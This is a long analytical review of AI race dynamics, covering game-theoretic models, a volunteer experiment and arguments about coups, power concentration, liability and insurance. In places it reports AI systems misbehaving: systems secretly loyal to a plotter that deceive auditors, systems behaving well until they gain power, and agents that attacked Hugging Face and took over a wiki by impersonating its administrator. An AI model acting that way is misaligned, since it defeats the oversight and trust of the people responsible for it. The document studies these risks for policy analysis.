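| It builds alone | +0.5 | −1 |
| Both build | −0.45 | −1.8 |
| Only the rival builds | −1.4 | −2.6 |

At a 5% chance of disaster, building alone is better than a mutual pause, so this is a prisoner's dilemma. At 20%, building alone is worse than a mutual pause but still better than letting the rival build alone, so it is an assurance game. With these values, the switch comes at 10%. More generally, if disaster is k times as bad as winning is good, the switch comes at a probability of 1/(1 + k), which is 1% when k is 99.

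The post responds to Hunter Ash, who argued that AI is unlike nuclear weapons. Countries can build nuclear weapons without using them, and fear of retaliation deters them from doing so. According to Ash, building superintelligence is the same act as using it, so a country that holds back can't retaliate against one that doesn't. He concluded that a treaty could work only if the chance of disaster were "well north of 50%". By the post's calculation, that is true only if winning would be at least as good as a disaster would be bad. Few people would value winning that highly when the disaster is human extinction, although one commenter suggested that a leader who expects superintelligence to save him from ageing and death might.

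A serious risk of disaster can make a mutual pause stable, as the post says. But the post understates the difficulty of pausing when it argues that a treaty would strictly need no enforcement once each side was sure of the other. If the risk is only just high enough to make a mutual pause stable, each side has to be almost certain that the other will pause. At an 11% chance of losing control, a side should pause only if it thinks its rival is at least 90% likely to do so. At a 20% chance, that threshold falls to about 44%.

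Fear of losing the race never turns an assurance game into a prisoner's dilemma, as the post points out, but it raises the trust needed for a pause. If the harm from losing is set at 3 instead of 1, and the chance of losing control is 20%, that trust rises from 44% to about 62%. Politicians who dwell on how terrible it would be to come second can therefore start a race between countries that would both rather pause.

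### Seeing that a rival has stopped

The tables treat caution as a single choice, but developers can watch each other and respond. In the model by Fudenberg and Koh, two firms keep improving their technology until each decides to stop for good. Better technology raises a firm's profit and lowers its rival's. Improving the most advanced technology also risks a disaster that ends both firms' profits, and this risk disappears once both have stopped.

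A firm deciding whether to keep developing its technology compares the growth in its profits with the risk of disaster. Suppose another month of development would raise all its future profits by 3% and carry a 2% chance of disaster. If its rival's technology stays where it is, the firm should continue, but it should stop if the chance of disaster is 4%. Fudenberg and Koh show that if both firms see immediately when the other stops, and each knows the other is rational, neither will go beyond the point where these two rates are equal. A firm that stops there knows its rival will see this and stop as well.

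Competition can still increase the danger. With the numbers from one of their examples, a firm whose rival never got started would stop after about 1.9 units of time. Two evenly matched firms could go on for about 3.5, by which time the rate of disaster is nearly twice as high. But the firm without a serious rival also accepts some danger for profit, so removing competition would not remove all the risk.

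If a firm stops and its rival takes a long time to notice, the firm falls behind while the danger continues. When the delay is long enough, it can be rational for both firms to race until disaster strikes, although there are also outcomes in which both stop. In another of Fudenberg and Koh's examples, racing until disaster is rational only if news of a stop takes 15 times as long to arrive, on average, as the disaster itself. Firms that are sure of each other's good sense could therefore avoid such a race even with very poor monitoring.

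Distrust is more damaging. Fudenberg and Koh next suppose that each firm might be a "crazy" one that never stops. In the same example, suppose news that a firm has stopped takes twice as long to arrive as a disaster does on average. If the firms think a rival is less than about 9% likely to be rational, they always race until disaster strikes. Between 9% and 17%, they may both stop at once or both race, depending on what they expect of each other. Above 17%, endless racing becomes less likely as that probability rises, and at 50% two rational firms have at most about a 4% chance of never stopping.

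These percentages are encouragingly low, but mainly because the example makes stopping attractive. If both firms stop at once, their future profits are worth about 8.5 times as much as if they race until disaster strikes. A developer who expects less from a safe stop would need to trust its rival more. The model also assumes that both firms know how dangerous the technology is at each stage, which no real developer knows.

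Fudenberg and Koh's results on information look very different from those of Armstrong and colleagues because the two models concern different kinds of knowledge. In Armstrong and colleagues' model, a leader that knows how capable its rival is can work out how much it must cut safety to stay ahead. In Fudenberg and Koh's, a firm that knows its rival has stopped has a reason to stop too. Outside inspectors could in principle confirm that a company has paused a training run without revealing how good its latest model is.

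However, detecting a rival's actions faster doesn't always help. If two firms plan to stop on the same day and each can quickly detect whether the other has stopped, each is tempted to continue a little longer and stop only after the other does. At moderate levels of trust, better monitoring can therefore undermine the plan at first, and make it safe for one firm to stop before the other only once detection is fast enough.

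### More competitors

Most of the models so far have two competitors, but more than two companies lead AI development. *The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) examines what happens as the number of competitors grows. In its model, firms compete to be the first to reach artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI that performs a wide range of mental tasks at least as well as people. Each firm divides its resources between speed and safety. When the same total resources are spread over more firms, the industry devotes a larger share to speed, so AGI arrives sooner and is more likely to end in catastrophe when it arrives.

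Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues also find a critical number of firms above which firms race even though they expect AGI to do them more harm than good. With fewer firms, each expects a net benefit from reaching AGI, even allowing for the danger. In UChicago News' *Competition may push AI firms to favor speed over safety*, Dziuda explains that a catastrophe will hurt a firm whether or not it takes part, "so they may as well participate and hope to be the one that wins." The same reasoning applies in the LessWrong post's example, where at a 20% chance of losing control, both sides expect to lose 1.8 by building, but each would lose 2.6 if it left the race to the other.

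This is the strongest version of the race argument because the firms in it are neither greedy nor mistaken about the danger. It is also one explanation for why the heads of AI companies spend billions on their technology while warning about it and asking for regulation. According to Bueno de Mesquita, a firm may support industry-wide rules because they relieve the pressure to match its rivals' speed.

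Giving every firm more resources always brings AGI closer. If the number of firms is below the critical number, it may also make AGI safer, because firms spend some of the extra money on safety, but above that number it makes AGI more dangerous. Limits on computing power could therefore make AGI less safe when there are few firms. Dziuda suggests combining policies that reduce the number of competitors with support for those that remain. A single firm can also help by convincingly committing to a slower and safer approach, since its competitors should then slow down as well.

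Adding competitors doesn't increase the danger in every model. In an earlier model by one of the same economists, Polborn (2025), the danger arises once there are two competitors, and adding more makes them less reckless. The two results can't both hold in general. The claim that any rivalry is more dangerous than none has much better support than the claim that six companies are more dangerous than three.

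Polborn also finds that the level of risk competitors can settle on depends only on the most reckless of them. Developers disagree about the danger. According to the LessWrong post, Amodei and Elon Musk have put the chance of an AI takeover at 10% or more, while Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, has said only that it is "not zero". With the values in the post's example, a developer who puts the risk at 20% wants to pause if the others do, but one who puts it at 5% wants to race regardless. The worried developer knows this and races too, even if the confident one is wrong about the risk.

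### People playing the race

People may not behave like the rational competitors in models. Fernández Domingos and Han (2026), in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, tested this with paid volunteers recruited online. The 338 people in their analysis played in pairs, each as a company in a technology race. In every round, a player chose either Safe development, which moved the company forward one step, or Unsafe development, which moved it one and a half. Unsafe development also earned more in that round, whatever the other player did.

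From the fifth round on, each round had a 20% chance of being the last. The player in front at the end won 100 points, worth £2, and players tied for the lead shared them. Only winners, including those who tied, risked losing all their points. Their chance of doing so was the share of rounds in which they had played Unsafe, multiplied by their group's maximum risk of 10%, 60% or 90%. For example, a winner in the 60% group who had played Unsafe half the time had a 30% chance of losing everything.

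From the second round on, players chose Unsafe 64% of the time when the maximum risk was 10%, and 56% of the time when it was either 60% or 90%. Fernández Domingos and Han had predicted that players would be more careful at 90% than at 60%, and that a player's general taste for risk, measured with a choice of gambles, would affect the results. The data supported neither prediction. The opponent's last move mattered much more, as a player's odds of choosing Unsafe were roughly twice as high if the opponent had just done so.

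The result in the paper's title, that falling behind drives people to play Unsafe, is weaker. Players who were behind did play Unsafe more often after a round in which both had played Safe, but the difference was barely statistically significant in one version of the analysis and not significant in another. After a player's own Unsafe round, the pattern tended to reverse. Fernández Domingos and Han found all these patterns by exploring the data after their predictions had failed, and they warn against treating them as causal.

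The rules of the game may also explain why a higher maximum risk made so little difference. In a game of nine rounds, two players who always choose Safe get 59 points each. If one of them plays Unsafe once, that player wins the whole prize and can expect about 99 points even in the 90% group. A very small cut in safety was therefore worth the risk in every group. Real competition may sometimes work this way, if a company can win a whole market by being a few weeks early. But only the winner was at risk in the experiment, whereas a loss of control over superintelligence would harm everyone. The experiment is therefore better evidence that people copy each other's recklessness than that they would race towards a shared disaster.

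Fernández Domingos and Han also built an evolutionary model of the game. In such models, members of a population start with different strategies and copy those who earn more, with occasional random changes, instead of calculating the best strategy. Fernández Domingos and Han cite a 2020 evolutionary model of an AI race, by Han and three other researchers, for the finding that the advantage of being first can make unsafe development attractive to each competitor even when it makes harm more likely. They add that earlier evolutionary models often left out competitors who respond to what their rivals do.

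Players in the new model can always play Safe, always play Unsafe, or start with either one and then copy their opponent's last move. When players have a strong tendency to adopt successful strategies, the population mostly plays Unsafe if the maximum risk is 10%. At 60%, most players start with Unsafe and then copy their opponent. At 90%, most start with Safe and then copy. A high enough private risk can therefore make caution spread without any agreement. But the model fits the volunteers' choices best when success has only a weak influence on strategy and behaviour is quite random, so the experiment supports the general trend the model predicts more than its details.

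Fernández Domingos and Han mention similar work on countries, including the 2022 paper *Safety Not Guaranteed* by Stafford, Trager and Dafoe. They say these models show how uncertainty, information and strategic competition can lead states to deploy risky technology or invest too little in making it safe. *Humans Are More Diverse* (2026) had leading language models play the same race in place of people and found that they followed more extreme policies than the human players. Executives who ask an AI system for advice on a race may therefore not get the advice a cautious colleague would give.

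### When the models predict no race to the bottom

The same models predict that competitors will keep their precautions in some circumstances, most simply when enmity is low, meaning that they don't much mind losing. Armstrong and colleagues find that teams that know nothing about anyone's capability choose complete safety whenever the range of capabilities is at least the enmity multiplied by the number of teams. With five teams, the range has to be at least 5 at enmity 1, but only 1 at enmity 0.2. Joint projects, shared discoveries, or an arrangement that gave every company a share of the winner's profits could lower enmity. A large lead has a similar effect, since a leader with nobody close behind is unlikely to lose by being careful.

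Fear of disaster can also stop a race, provided that the competitors agree on the danger and can see each other stop. This works best if a loser's system is dangerous too. The LessWrong post assumes that only the winner's superintelligence matters. If a system that comes second can also escape control and destroy everyone, each additional developer adds another chance of disaster, and if the risk is high enough, a developer is better off pausing even if its rival doesn't. *Against Racing to AGI* goes further and argues that racing is a mistake even from the racer's own point of view.

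A disaster that remains possible after everyone has stopped has the opposite effect. Fudenberg and Koh consider a technology that stays dangerous once it exists, for instance because companies continue to use it. Firms that stop still face the risk, so they give up profits without making themselves safe. Only the extra danger from going further deters them, so a danger that is severe but no longer rising does not hold them back. Firms that already expect a disaster also have less future profit to protect. In this case, warnings that existing systems are very dangerous could prolong a race.

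All these models treat each competitor as a single decision-maker with fixed aims, although a real company has staff who may resign, investors who may want growth, and customers who may leave after an accident. Governments appear as competitors or as possible regulators, but rarely as both, though the United States is both. The models' predictions also depend on how large enmity is, how fast news travels and how likely a disaster is, none of which can be worked out from the models themselves.

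The models' most important simplification for the question of human oversight is to treat safety as a single quantity that only slows a developer down. In *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025), for example, two states choose how long to study safety before deploying AGI, and the chance that the system is safe rises steadily with the time they spend. Real precautions vary widely in how much time they take, and a developer under pressure would drop the slowest first, such as human review of every experiment. The models therefore give good reason to expect shorter testing and fewer checks, but a developer would give up the choice of its next model only in a very close race, because making that choice takes little time by comparison.

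## The argument that superintelligence attracts those who want power

In the race models, competitors take large risks only if they badly want to win or badly fear a rival's victory. Power might be reason enough to risk a catastrophe, even though lost sales may not be. Rulers and owners now depend on soldiers, officials and employees, who can refuse to cooperate. A superintelligent system could do their work, and someone who commanded it might value it far above the revenue it earned. Someone who only feared that a rival would command it would have almost as strong a reason to build it first.

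### Replacing the people who can refuse

A president who orders the army to close parliament needs officers to pass on the order, soldiers to carry it out and officials to run the country afterwards. Many coups fail because too few of these people cooperate. *AI-Enabled Coups* (Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar, 2025) examines how a small group could use AI to seize control of a state without their help.

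A head of government could gain power most directly by replacing staff with AI systems that obey no one else. Each replacement could have an ordinary justification, such as lower cost or faster work. But the replacements would also remove soldiers who might desert and officials who might leak to newspapers. The systems would resist an illegal order only if their developers had trained them to, and the leader buying them could ask the developers not to.

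Someone with enough control over an AI system's training could make it secretly loyal to a plotter who has no official authority. The system would appear to serve its users, and armies and ministries would install it themselves. The plotter would not have to corrupt every system, just as a few battalions have been enough for a coup when the rest of the army did not intervene. If AI systems train their successors, they could also pass the loyalty on.

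Davidson and colleagues also worry about exclusive access. If a company's best internal system is far ahead of any system outside the company, the few people who can use it have something like a huge expert staff. They could use it to break into military networks, design weapons or plan a takeover before anyone else has a comparable system to defend with.

Elites, as well as dictators, would benefit from no longer needing other people. In *The Political-Economic Risks of AI*, the Oxford economist Carvalho (2025) points out that European elites gave up wealth and power in the nineteenth and twentieth centuries partly because riots and strikes threatened their safety and their factories. If machines do the work and AI systems suppress dissent, elites lose that reason to support public schools, welfare and democracy. Carvalho therefore thinks controlling AI is only half the problem, and the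 other half is "who controls those who control the AI". He presents the worst case as a tail risk, an unlikely but catastrophic outcome.

### The comparison with oil

Kulveit and colleagues briefly compared an automated economy to a state funded by oil. Drago and Laine (2025) develop this comparison into a full argument in *The Intelligence Curse*. In their view, powerful organisations look after people because people earn them money or can threaten their position. A state that taxes wages gains from good schools and fair courts, while a state funded by oil needs only enough workers to export the oil.

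Drago and Laine expect AI to have the same effect on governments and companies. Parents may still want human teachers, but a government that won't be taxing their children's wages has no financial reason to pay for the school. Drago and Laine think the effect will be stronger than with oil, which runs out and still takes people to manage. They suggest that the curse will have begun if AI companies come to provide as large a share of state revenue as oil does in some countries, which is about 30% in Norway and 75% in Saudi Arabia. In 2022, corporate taxes made up 11.5% of the average state's revenue in the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries.

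However, oil states have differed widely in how they treat their people. Between 1995 and 2014, Oman and Equatorial Guinea both earned slightly more than $8,000 per person from natural resources, and each had kept the same autocrat since the 1970s. Between 1971 and 2010, deaths of young children per thousand births fell from 159 to 9 in Oman, but only from 263 to 109 in Equatorial Guinea. The political scientists Eibl and Hertog, whose work The Intelligence Curse draws on, attribute the generosity of rulers like Oman's to fear of revolt. Norway was already a stable democracy when it found oil, and its oil fund now holds more than $300,000 per citizen.

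So people can do well under a government that doesn't need their work, provided they can vote it out or threaten to revolt. The oil comparison supports a weaker conclusion than the word "curse" suggests, because losing economic value is most dangerous for people who have no other way to pressure their rulers. Drago and Laine reply that AI would weaken the threat of revolt too, since the state could spot plots early and put down uprisings with drones. They expect democracies to fare better than autocracies, but loyal AI systems could also help a leader end a democracy.

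### From market power to political power

Companies could gain this kind of power without planning a coup. Carvalho describes a series of steps that would each look reasonable at the time. A government that is afraid of China and desperate for economic growth exempts AI developers from rules on land use, energy and data. It then helps finance them, favours a few leading companies and guards their models against theft. He calls the resulting partnership of companies and security agencies the "AI complex".

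Businesses that have replaced their staff with AI cannot easily go back, so the leading developers can raise prices until they take most of their customers' profits. They can also refuse service. Losing access to the best models would make a company fall behind its competitors and would affect a country much like a general strike of its office workers. The government, which was supposed to supervise the developers, has become their partner and would share their losses if it restrained them.

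### Why a small lead might seem decisive

The largest gain for those who seek power would be a decisive strategic advantage, Bostrom's term for a lead big enough to let its holder dominate the whole world. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (Amadori, Behrens and colleagues, 2025) uses the name "dominance doctrine" for the belief that whoever builds superintelligence first will get this advantage. According to this doctrine, once AI systems do most AI research, the developer with the best systems also improves them fastest, so its lead grows. The leader would then use its systems to invent new weapons and defences, and could eventually disable its rivals' forces and AI projects with little loss to itself.

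A short delay could then matter a great deal. In *Superintelligence Strategy*, Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) consider AI research that runs ten times as fast as today's, so that a decade of progress takes a year. At that speed, a rival three months behind lacks two and a half years of progress at today's pace. Amadori and colleagues quote Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, who thought that "a lead of mere months could be decisive". They also quote a pitch to investors in which Anthropic predicted that the companies with the best models of 2025 and 2026 would get too far ahead for anyone to catch up.

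But the rival in this example still arrives three months later, so the lead is decisive only if the leader uses those months to do something the rival cannot undo. Keep The Future Human similarly argues that getting there first is not enough, because the winner must also stop everyone else from getting there.

Belief in a decisive advantage can make very large risks look worthwhile. Suppose a government can either rush or spend an extra year on safety. If it rushes, it has a 90% chance of building superintelligence before its rival, but a 20% chance of losing control of what it builds. If it takes the extra year, these chances are 50% and 2%. Its rival is careful and also has a 2% chance of losing control. The government values its own safe success at 1 and a loss of control by either side at 0. Its best choice depends on how it values a safe success by the rival:

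| Value of the rival's safe success | Expected value of rushing | Expected value of the extra year |
|---|---|---|
| 0, because the rival would dominate the world | 0.72 | 0.49 |
| 0.8, because the rival would only be somewhat stronger | 0.80 | 0.88 |

A government that expects the winner to dominate the world rushes and accepts ten times the risk of losing control, while one that expects to live tolerably with a stronger rival takes the extra year. With these numbers, a government switches between the two choices when it values the rival's success at about 0.59. In the terms of Armstrong and colleagues' model, the prospect of a decisive advantage raises enmity.

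Hendrycks and colleagues compare the first attitude to the Cold War slogan "Better dead than Red", which treated defeat by communism as worse than risking nuclear war. They contrast this attitude with that of the physicist Arthur Compton toward the first atomic test, which some scientists feared might ignite the atmosphere. Compton would accept at most a three-in-a-million chance of that. The 20% chance in the example is more than 60,000 times as high.

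### Whether anyone could get that far ahead

There are good reasons to doubt that a small lead would be decisive. *Against Racing to AGI* suggests thinking of AI progress as a long series of capability levels. A state at level 30 might dominate one at level 15, but probably not one at level 29. If progress is gradual, several competing systems will be close to the best one at any time, and no single step will let its owner dominate the others.

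Followers can also copy a leading model, either by training their own models on its answers, which is cheaper than discovering everything themselves, or by stealing it. *Against Racing to AGI* put AI companies at level two or three in 2025 on a five-level scale of security, where the top level means protection against the best-resourced states, and did not expect quick improvement. A thief would still need the skill and computing power to use the stolen model. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025) uses the United States and China as evidence that leads do not last. The United States had about ten times as much computing infrastructure for AI as China and attracted $109 billion of private AI investment in 2024 against China's $9.3 billion, yet this did not give it a lasting lead in capability.

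Even a huge lead in software has to be turned into physical equipment before it can defeat an army. Drones need factories, and new weapons need testing. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* predicts that AI will speed up mathematics and computer science much more than it speeds up fields that rely on slow or expensive experiments. The political scientist James Fearon, whom *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* cites, doubts that even superintelligence could find every submarine or stop every missile, because the other side would take countermeasures.

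People who believe in a decisive lead can answer some of these objections. Much of AI research is software, so a developer with a series of better algorithms might pull ahead faster than others could copy them, though nobody knows whether such gains would soon run out. The leader could also launch a cyberattack without building factories. Governments could make copying harder by guarding models more closely or restricting who may build them. Carvalho accepts that cheap, widely available AI would weaken the leading developers, but thinks that large companies selling applications of AI could then gain similar power.

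These objections apply better to world domination than to a coup. If a Chinese company copied the software behind an American leader's obedient automated army, that leader would be no weaker at home. Americans would be protected if other people in the country had systems as good as the leader's, or if the army still needed soldiers. Coup plotters also would not need new weapons if they controlled the army's existing ones.

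The law is the usual protection against a coup, but a court order stops a president only if officials and soldiers obey it, and AI would replace those people. Davidson and colleagues therefore want legal limits built into AI systems before armies and ministries depend on them. Developers would train their models to refuse to help with a coup and let outsiders test the models for secret loyalties. Governments would buy from several developers so that no single person could corrupt every system. These measures seem feasible, but a government already planning to escape legal limits would not want to adopt them.

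### How rivals might respond to a bid for dominance

Hendrycks and colleagues argue that a state's bid for superintelligence threatens its rivals, because the state can dominate them if it keeps control of the system, and the system may destroy them if it doesn't. They expect rivals to sabotage any such project and think fear of sabotage will deter states from starting one. They call this deterrence "Mutual Assured AI Malfunction", after the "mutual assured destruction" that deterred nuclear war.

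The sabotage could escalate gradually. A state would begin by spying on the project, then bribe insiders or use hackers to secretly spoil its training runs. If that failed, it could openly attack the data centres' cooling or power supply, and finally bomb them. Hendrycks and colleagues consider defence impractical, because hypersonic missiles can reach any data centre above ground, and building one deep underground could take three to five times as long. They mention that the United States seriously considered crippling China's nuclear programme in the early 1960s.

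This kind of deterrence would let foreign governments oversee a developer whose own government might not want to. Hendrycks and colleagues hope states would use the threat to demand inspections, which would let those states leave ordinary AI services alone. They recommend building data centres far from cities and agreeing in advance on what would provoke which response.

The main weakness is that rivals have to recognise a bid for dominance in time. According to *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, AI capabilities are much harder to count than planes or missiles, and current assessments of them are often inaccurate. A breakthrough in algorithms might not visibly change the data centre where it happens. Rivals could therefore strike too late, or attack a harmless project. Fear of sabotage also gives a developer reasons to work secretly and finish quickly, neither of which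 helps safety. *Keep The Future Human* is more pessimistic, and expects the attacks to continue until no party can race to build AI or no party can attack. Either outcome would probably mean a catastrophic war.

Foreign deterrence would also do little to prevent a coup at home. Rival states have a strong reason to stop another state from dominating them, but much less reason to care who governs that state.

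### Control by the owner and control by the public

Someone who wants power needs systems that obey. A general planning a coup could not rely on drones that might support a different leader. People who want power therefore have reason to support reliable off switches, close monitoring and research on making AI follow instructions, as long as they are the ones giving the instructions.

Someone who wants power also has reason to escape other people's control. A board could dismiss a chief executive who misused the company's systems, a regulator could discover that the systems were secretly loyal to one person, a court could block a leader's orders, and voters could remove that leader. An ambitious owner would ideally have complete control of a system that nobody else could question. The desire for power is therefore a reason to doubt that developers would knowingly give up their own control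 over superintelligence, but also to expect them to resist control by the public.

The dominance doctrine assumes that the owner can keep control. On the forum LessWrong, a reader of *The Intelligence Curse* doubted this. The reader argued that an AI able to automate the whole economy would already be dangerous, and that developers who barely understood it would lose control before anyone could use it to get rich at other people's expense. If that is right, wanting an obedient AI is not enough to get one.

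People who want power may also risk losing control of a superintelligence to get it. The government in the earlier example wanted an obedient superintelligence in both cases, but it accepted a 20% chance of a disobedient one when it thought a careful rival would otherwise rule the world. In such a race, the owner can give up both its own control and the public's to move faster.

A coup creates a similar danger even without a race. A commenter on *AI-Enabled Coups* pointed out that people who use AI to seize power have to trust it to do the job, and can't easily have other humans check it. If the AI has aims of its own, it could take power for itself. Secret loyalties probably make this worse, because a plotter who trains a system to deceive its auditors can't ask the company's safety team to check that it isn't also deceiving the plotter.

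## The argument that owners profit from keeping control

Anyone who hopes to seize power with AI needs it to obey, and so does an ordinary business. A bank that buys an AI system to approve loans wants it to follow the bank's lending rules. If the system follows other rules, the bank stops paying the developer for it. If it does serious damage, the developer may also face lawsuits, a ban or bankruptcy. On this view, the profit motive keeps AI systems under human control because neglecting oversight would be a bad business decision for the developer.

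### Control as a selling point

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor make the fullest case for this in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology* (2025). They expect AI to change the economy as profoundly as electricity did, but over decades. They consider the usual idea of superintelligence incoherent, because people who use AI become more capable along with it. They also expect people to stay in charge, mainly because of market forces: "Poorly controlled AI will be too error prone to make business sense." As machines take over other tasks, more and more jobs would consist of instructing and supervising AI systems.

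Companies try a new system on small tasks before they trust it with large ones. If a robot sent to fetch paperclips as quickly as possible steals them from the shop, its owner shuts it down and has it redesigned, so it never gets to run a factory. Failures also make buyers cautious. The health software company Epic offered hospitals a tool for predicting sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The tool seemed accurate in internal tests, but it relied partly on whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics for sepsis. In hospitals it missed two thirds of cases. Narayanan and Kapoor compiled about 50 uses of software to make decisions about individuals, such as predicting crime or child maltreatment, and found that most still rely on simple, decades-old statistical methods.

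Buyers care about more than a system's average accuracy. If it is right 95% of the time but nobody can tell which 5% will be wrong, someone has to check everything. The Berkman Klein Center (2026) describes a paper by Kapoor, Narayanan and others that suggests developers should measure reliability separately from accuracy because reliability has lagged behind.

Narayanan and Kapoor's main example of safety helping companies succeed is self-driving cars. Waymo introduced its cars cautiously and has the best safety record of the four companies they compare. Cruise expanded more aggressively, had worse safety results, lost its licence, fell behind Waymo and prepared to shut down. Uber had to sell its self-driving unit, which was notoriously lax about safety. Tesla faces lawsuits and regulators' scrutiny, though it is unclear how much these will cost it. Narayanan and Kapoor believe that safety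 helped to cause success. Four companies are too few to establish that, and it was a regulator that took away Cruise's licence, so the example is better evidence that markets and regulators together reward safety than that markets alone do.

Narayanan and Kapoor don't claim that markets alone will keep AI under human control. Garment factories, meatpackers, steamboat operators and mines all competed by neglecting safety until regulation made them pay for the consequences. Social media companies still have little reason to change, because they rarely pay for any harm their recommendation algorithms do. Researchers still dispute how much harm that is, whereas when a car hits someone, it is clear which company made the car. The profit motive protects human control best where people can see the harm and trace it to a product.

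They also agree with part of the economic argument against oversight. They expect a company that has people approve every action either to lose to less careful competitors or to end up with staff who approve everything without looking. They think control will survive in forms that take less staff time, such as audits, alarms that alert a person when something unusual happens, automatic cut-offs, and designs that let people undo a system's actions. This is plausible, since a company that reviews one experiment in a hundred keeps nearly all of its speed.

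In September 2025 Narayanan and Kapoor defended their essay in their newsletter, AI as Normal Technology. They wrote that controlling AI "doesn't even seem particularly hard" and needs no scientific breakthroughs. They don't expect recursive self-improvement to produce superintelligence, because many of the obstacles to powerful AI lie outside the system's own design. But they conceded in a footnote that they are more likely to be wrong if someone achieves recursive self-improvement. One of the essays in their *At a glance*, from August 2026, gives early evidence that AI agents could not yet do open-ended AI research. A month later Amodei wrote that recursive self-improvement was starting across the industry.

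*The AI-as-Normal-Technology view of loss-of-control incidents* (Kapoor and Narayanan, 2026) lists several incidents at OpenAI and Anthropic from the summer of 2026, including an attack on Hugging Face by hundreds of OpenAI's agents, and offers a middle ground between the cybersecurity and AI safety communities. The attack doesn't refute the claim that developers want control, since OpenAI gained nothing from it. But it counts against the claim that control is easy, because OpenAI had strong commercial reasons to contain its agents and failed.

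### Liability and insurance

Customers care about a company's reputation, but its AI system can also harm people who aren't customers. Liability law lets those people make the company pay for harm that would otherwise be an externality. In the earlier break-even example, this raises the company's share of the loss, so the company keeps checking for longer.

The incentive stops growing once the damage exceeds what the company is worth. Imagine a developer worth $100 billion that could lower its chance of a major accident this year from 2% to 1% by adopting a new safety measure. On average, the measure prevents 1% of the damage that such an accident would do. But the victims can't collect more than the developer has:

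| Damage from an accident | Average damage the measure prevents | Most the developer would pay for it |
|---|---|---|
| $10 billion | $100 million | $100 million |
| $100 billion | $1 billion | $1 billion |
| $1 trillion | $10 billion | $1 billion |
| $10 trillion | $100 billion | $1 billion |

Liability works well in the first two rows. In the third, the developer would refuse to spend $2 billion on a measure that prevents $10 billion of damage on average. Economists call such a company "judgment-proof" because no court can make it pay the full damages. Its shareholders can lose only the value of their shares.

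This limit also makes some gambles profitable for owners even when the expected harm exceeds the expected benefit. If releasing a model has a 90% chance of adding $50 billion to the developer's value and a 10% chance of doing $1 trillion of damage, the owners expect to gain $45 billion and lose $10 billion, so they release it. When all the damage is counted, the release loses $55 billion on average.

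*Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026) reports a survey of 272 experts on 24 AI risks. Assuming that companies and governments carried on as usual, the experts gave 18 of the risks at least a 10% chance of causing a catastrophe (for example, more than a million deaths or more than $100 billion in losses) within five years. They put the chance at about 17% for competition between developers or states. These figures are personal judgements. The experts held developers and governments most responsible for dealing with the risks, but thought users and the public were most vulnerable to them. Saeri and colleagues point out that this gives those who could reduce the danger too little reason to do so.

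A smaller accident may cost owners much more than the damage it does. If an accident that costs its victims $10 billion leads a government to ban the developer's only product, the owners could lose all $100 billion. Fear of a ban may therefore make a developer more careful than liability alone would. But owners can't lose more than their stake, so the largest disasters still deter them no more than bankruptcy does.

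Insurance could in principle fix this. If the law required the developer to insure itself for $1 trillion, an insurer would have to charge at least $20 billion a year for a 2% risk, but only $10 billion if the developer adopted the safety measure. The developer would then be willing to spend $2 billion on the measure. It might also decide that the system wasn't worth building at that premium. The law would have to require the insurance, because a company has no reason to insure itself against claims it could never pay.

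No ordinary insurer could pay out $1 trillion, though. With a policy capped at $20 billion, the measure would lower the premium by only $200 million. The developer would also save $1 billion by protecting its own $100 billion, but the total of $1.2 billion is too little to justify the measure's $2 billion cost.

Insurers also need to estimate the probability of a catastrophe to price the risk. Car insurers can count past crashes, but Narayanan and Kapoor argue that AI catastrophes have no useful record of similar events, and that estimates of their probability vary by orders of magnitude. They use this to argue against basing policy on such estimates. The uncertainty is just as much a problem for relying on insurers to keep developers careful, because an insurer that estimates a 1% risk at 0.01% will charge a hundredth of the right price. Insurance also couldn't compensate anyone for a disaster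 that killed everyone.

### Failures that come too late or stay hidden

A company can learn from small, obvious mistakes, such as a robot stealing paperclips, but it can't learn about rare disasters this way. As the earlier calculation showed, even a long record without a disaster is very weak evidence of safety.

Narayanan and Kapoor recognise that a company may also be so big that its failure would bring down civilisation. Their example is an AI agent that controls almost every consumer device and causes a catastrophic loss of data. The company would go out of business, but that would do little to help anyone else. They regard such a concentration of power as a bigger problem than AI accidents and want governments to prevent it. Human control then depends on preventing that concentration as well as on the profit motive.

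Testing systems on small tasks also fails if a system behaves well only until it has enough power to stop behaving well. Narayanan and Kapoor treat this as an engineering problem that developers can address by inspecting the inside of a system, using other AI systems to look for deception, and adding further defences in case these checks miss it. That may work, but developers have to pay for a search that often finds nothing.

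Companies can also hide failures. In 2026, OpenAI's agents took over an old German-language wiki and used it as a message board to work together on tasks. They imitated the administrator's account by replacing one letter of the name with a nearly identical Cyrillic one. According to *AI Agents Are Not Going “Rogue”* (Moody, 2026), OpenAI seems to have known about this for many months before it became public. Customers, courts and insurers can't punish a company for something they haven't heard of. If only a fifth of harmful failures become public, a company can expect to pay for only about a fifth of the damage. Liability may even make this worse, because the threat of lawsuits and bans gives a company a reason to hide accidents as well as to prevent them.

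### Why a state might lose by racing

Narayanan and Kapoor apply similar reasoning to countries. Governments raced to build nuclear weapons but not unsafe nuclear power stations, because an accident mostly harms the country that built the station. They expect careless use of AI, like careless use of nuclear power, to mostly harm the country responsible. However, they leave out military AI, where a race between states seems most likely.

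In *The Manhattan Trap*, Katzke and Futerman (2024) address the military case by responding to proposals that the United States build superintelligence in a crash programme like the Manhattan Project. In 2024 a commission that advises Congress on China recommended such a programme for artificial general intelligence. Katzke and Futerman accept two of its supporters' assumptions for the sake of argument: that superintelligence would give the first state to build it a decisive military advantage, even over countries with nuclear weapons, and that states understand this and act rationally to survive. They derive three dangers from these assumptions.

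One danger is war, because rivals might attack the leader's data centres, as Hendrycks and colleagues also expect. The leader would be safe if its rivals didn't realise what superintelligence could do, but then they wouldn't be racing and it would have no reason to hurry. It could try to work in secret, but construction and energy use would probably reveal the project. Its rivals might also hold back because they expected to win, but that would require a race so close that nobody had time for safety. Rivals will keep up if they can steal the leader's research, and they have more reason to attack if they can't.

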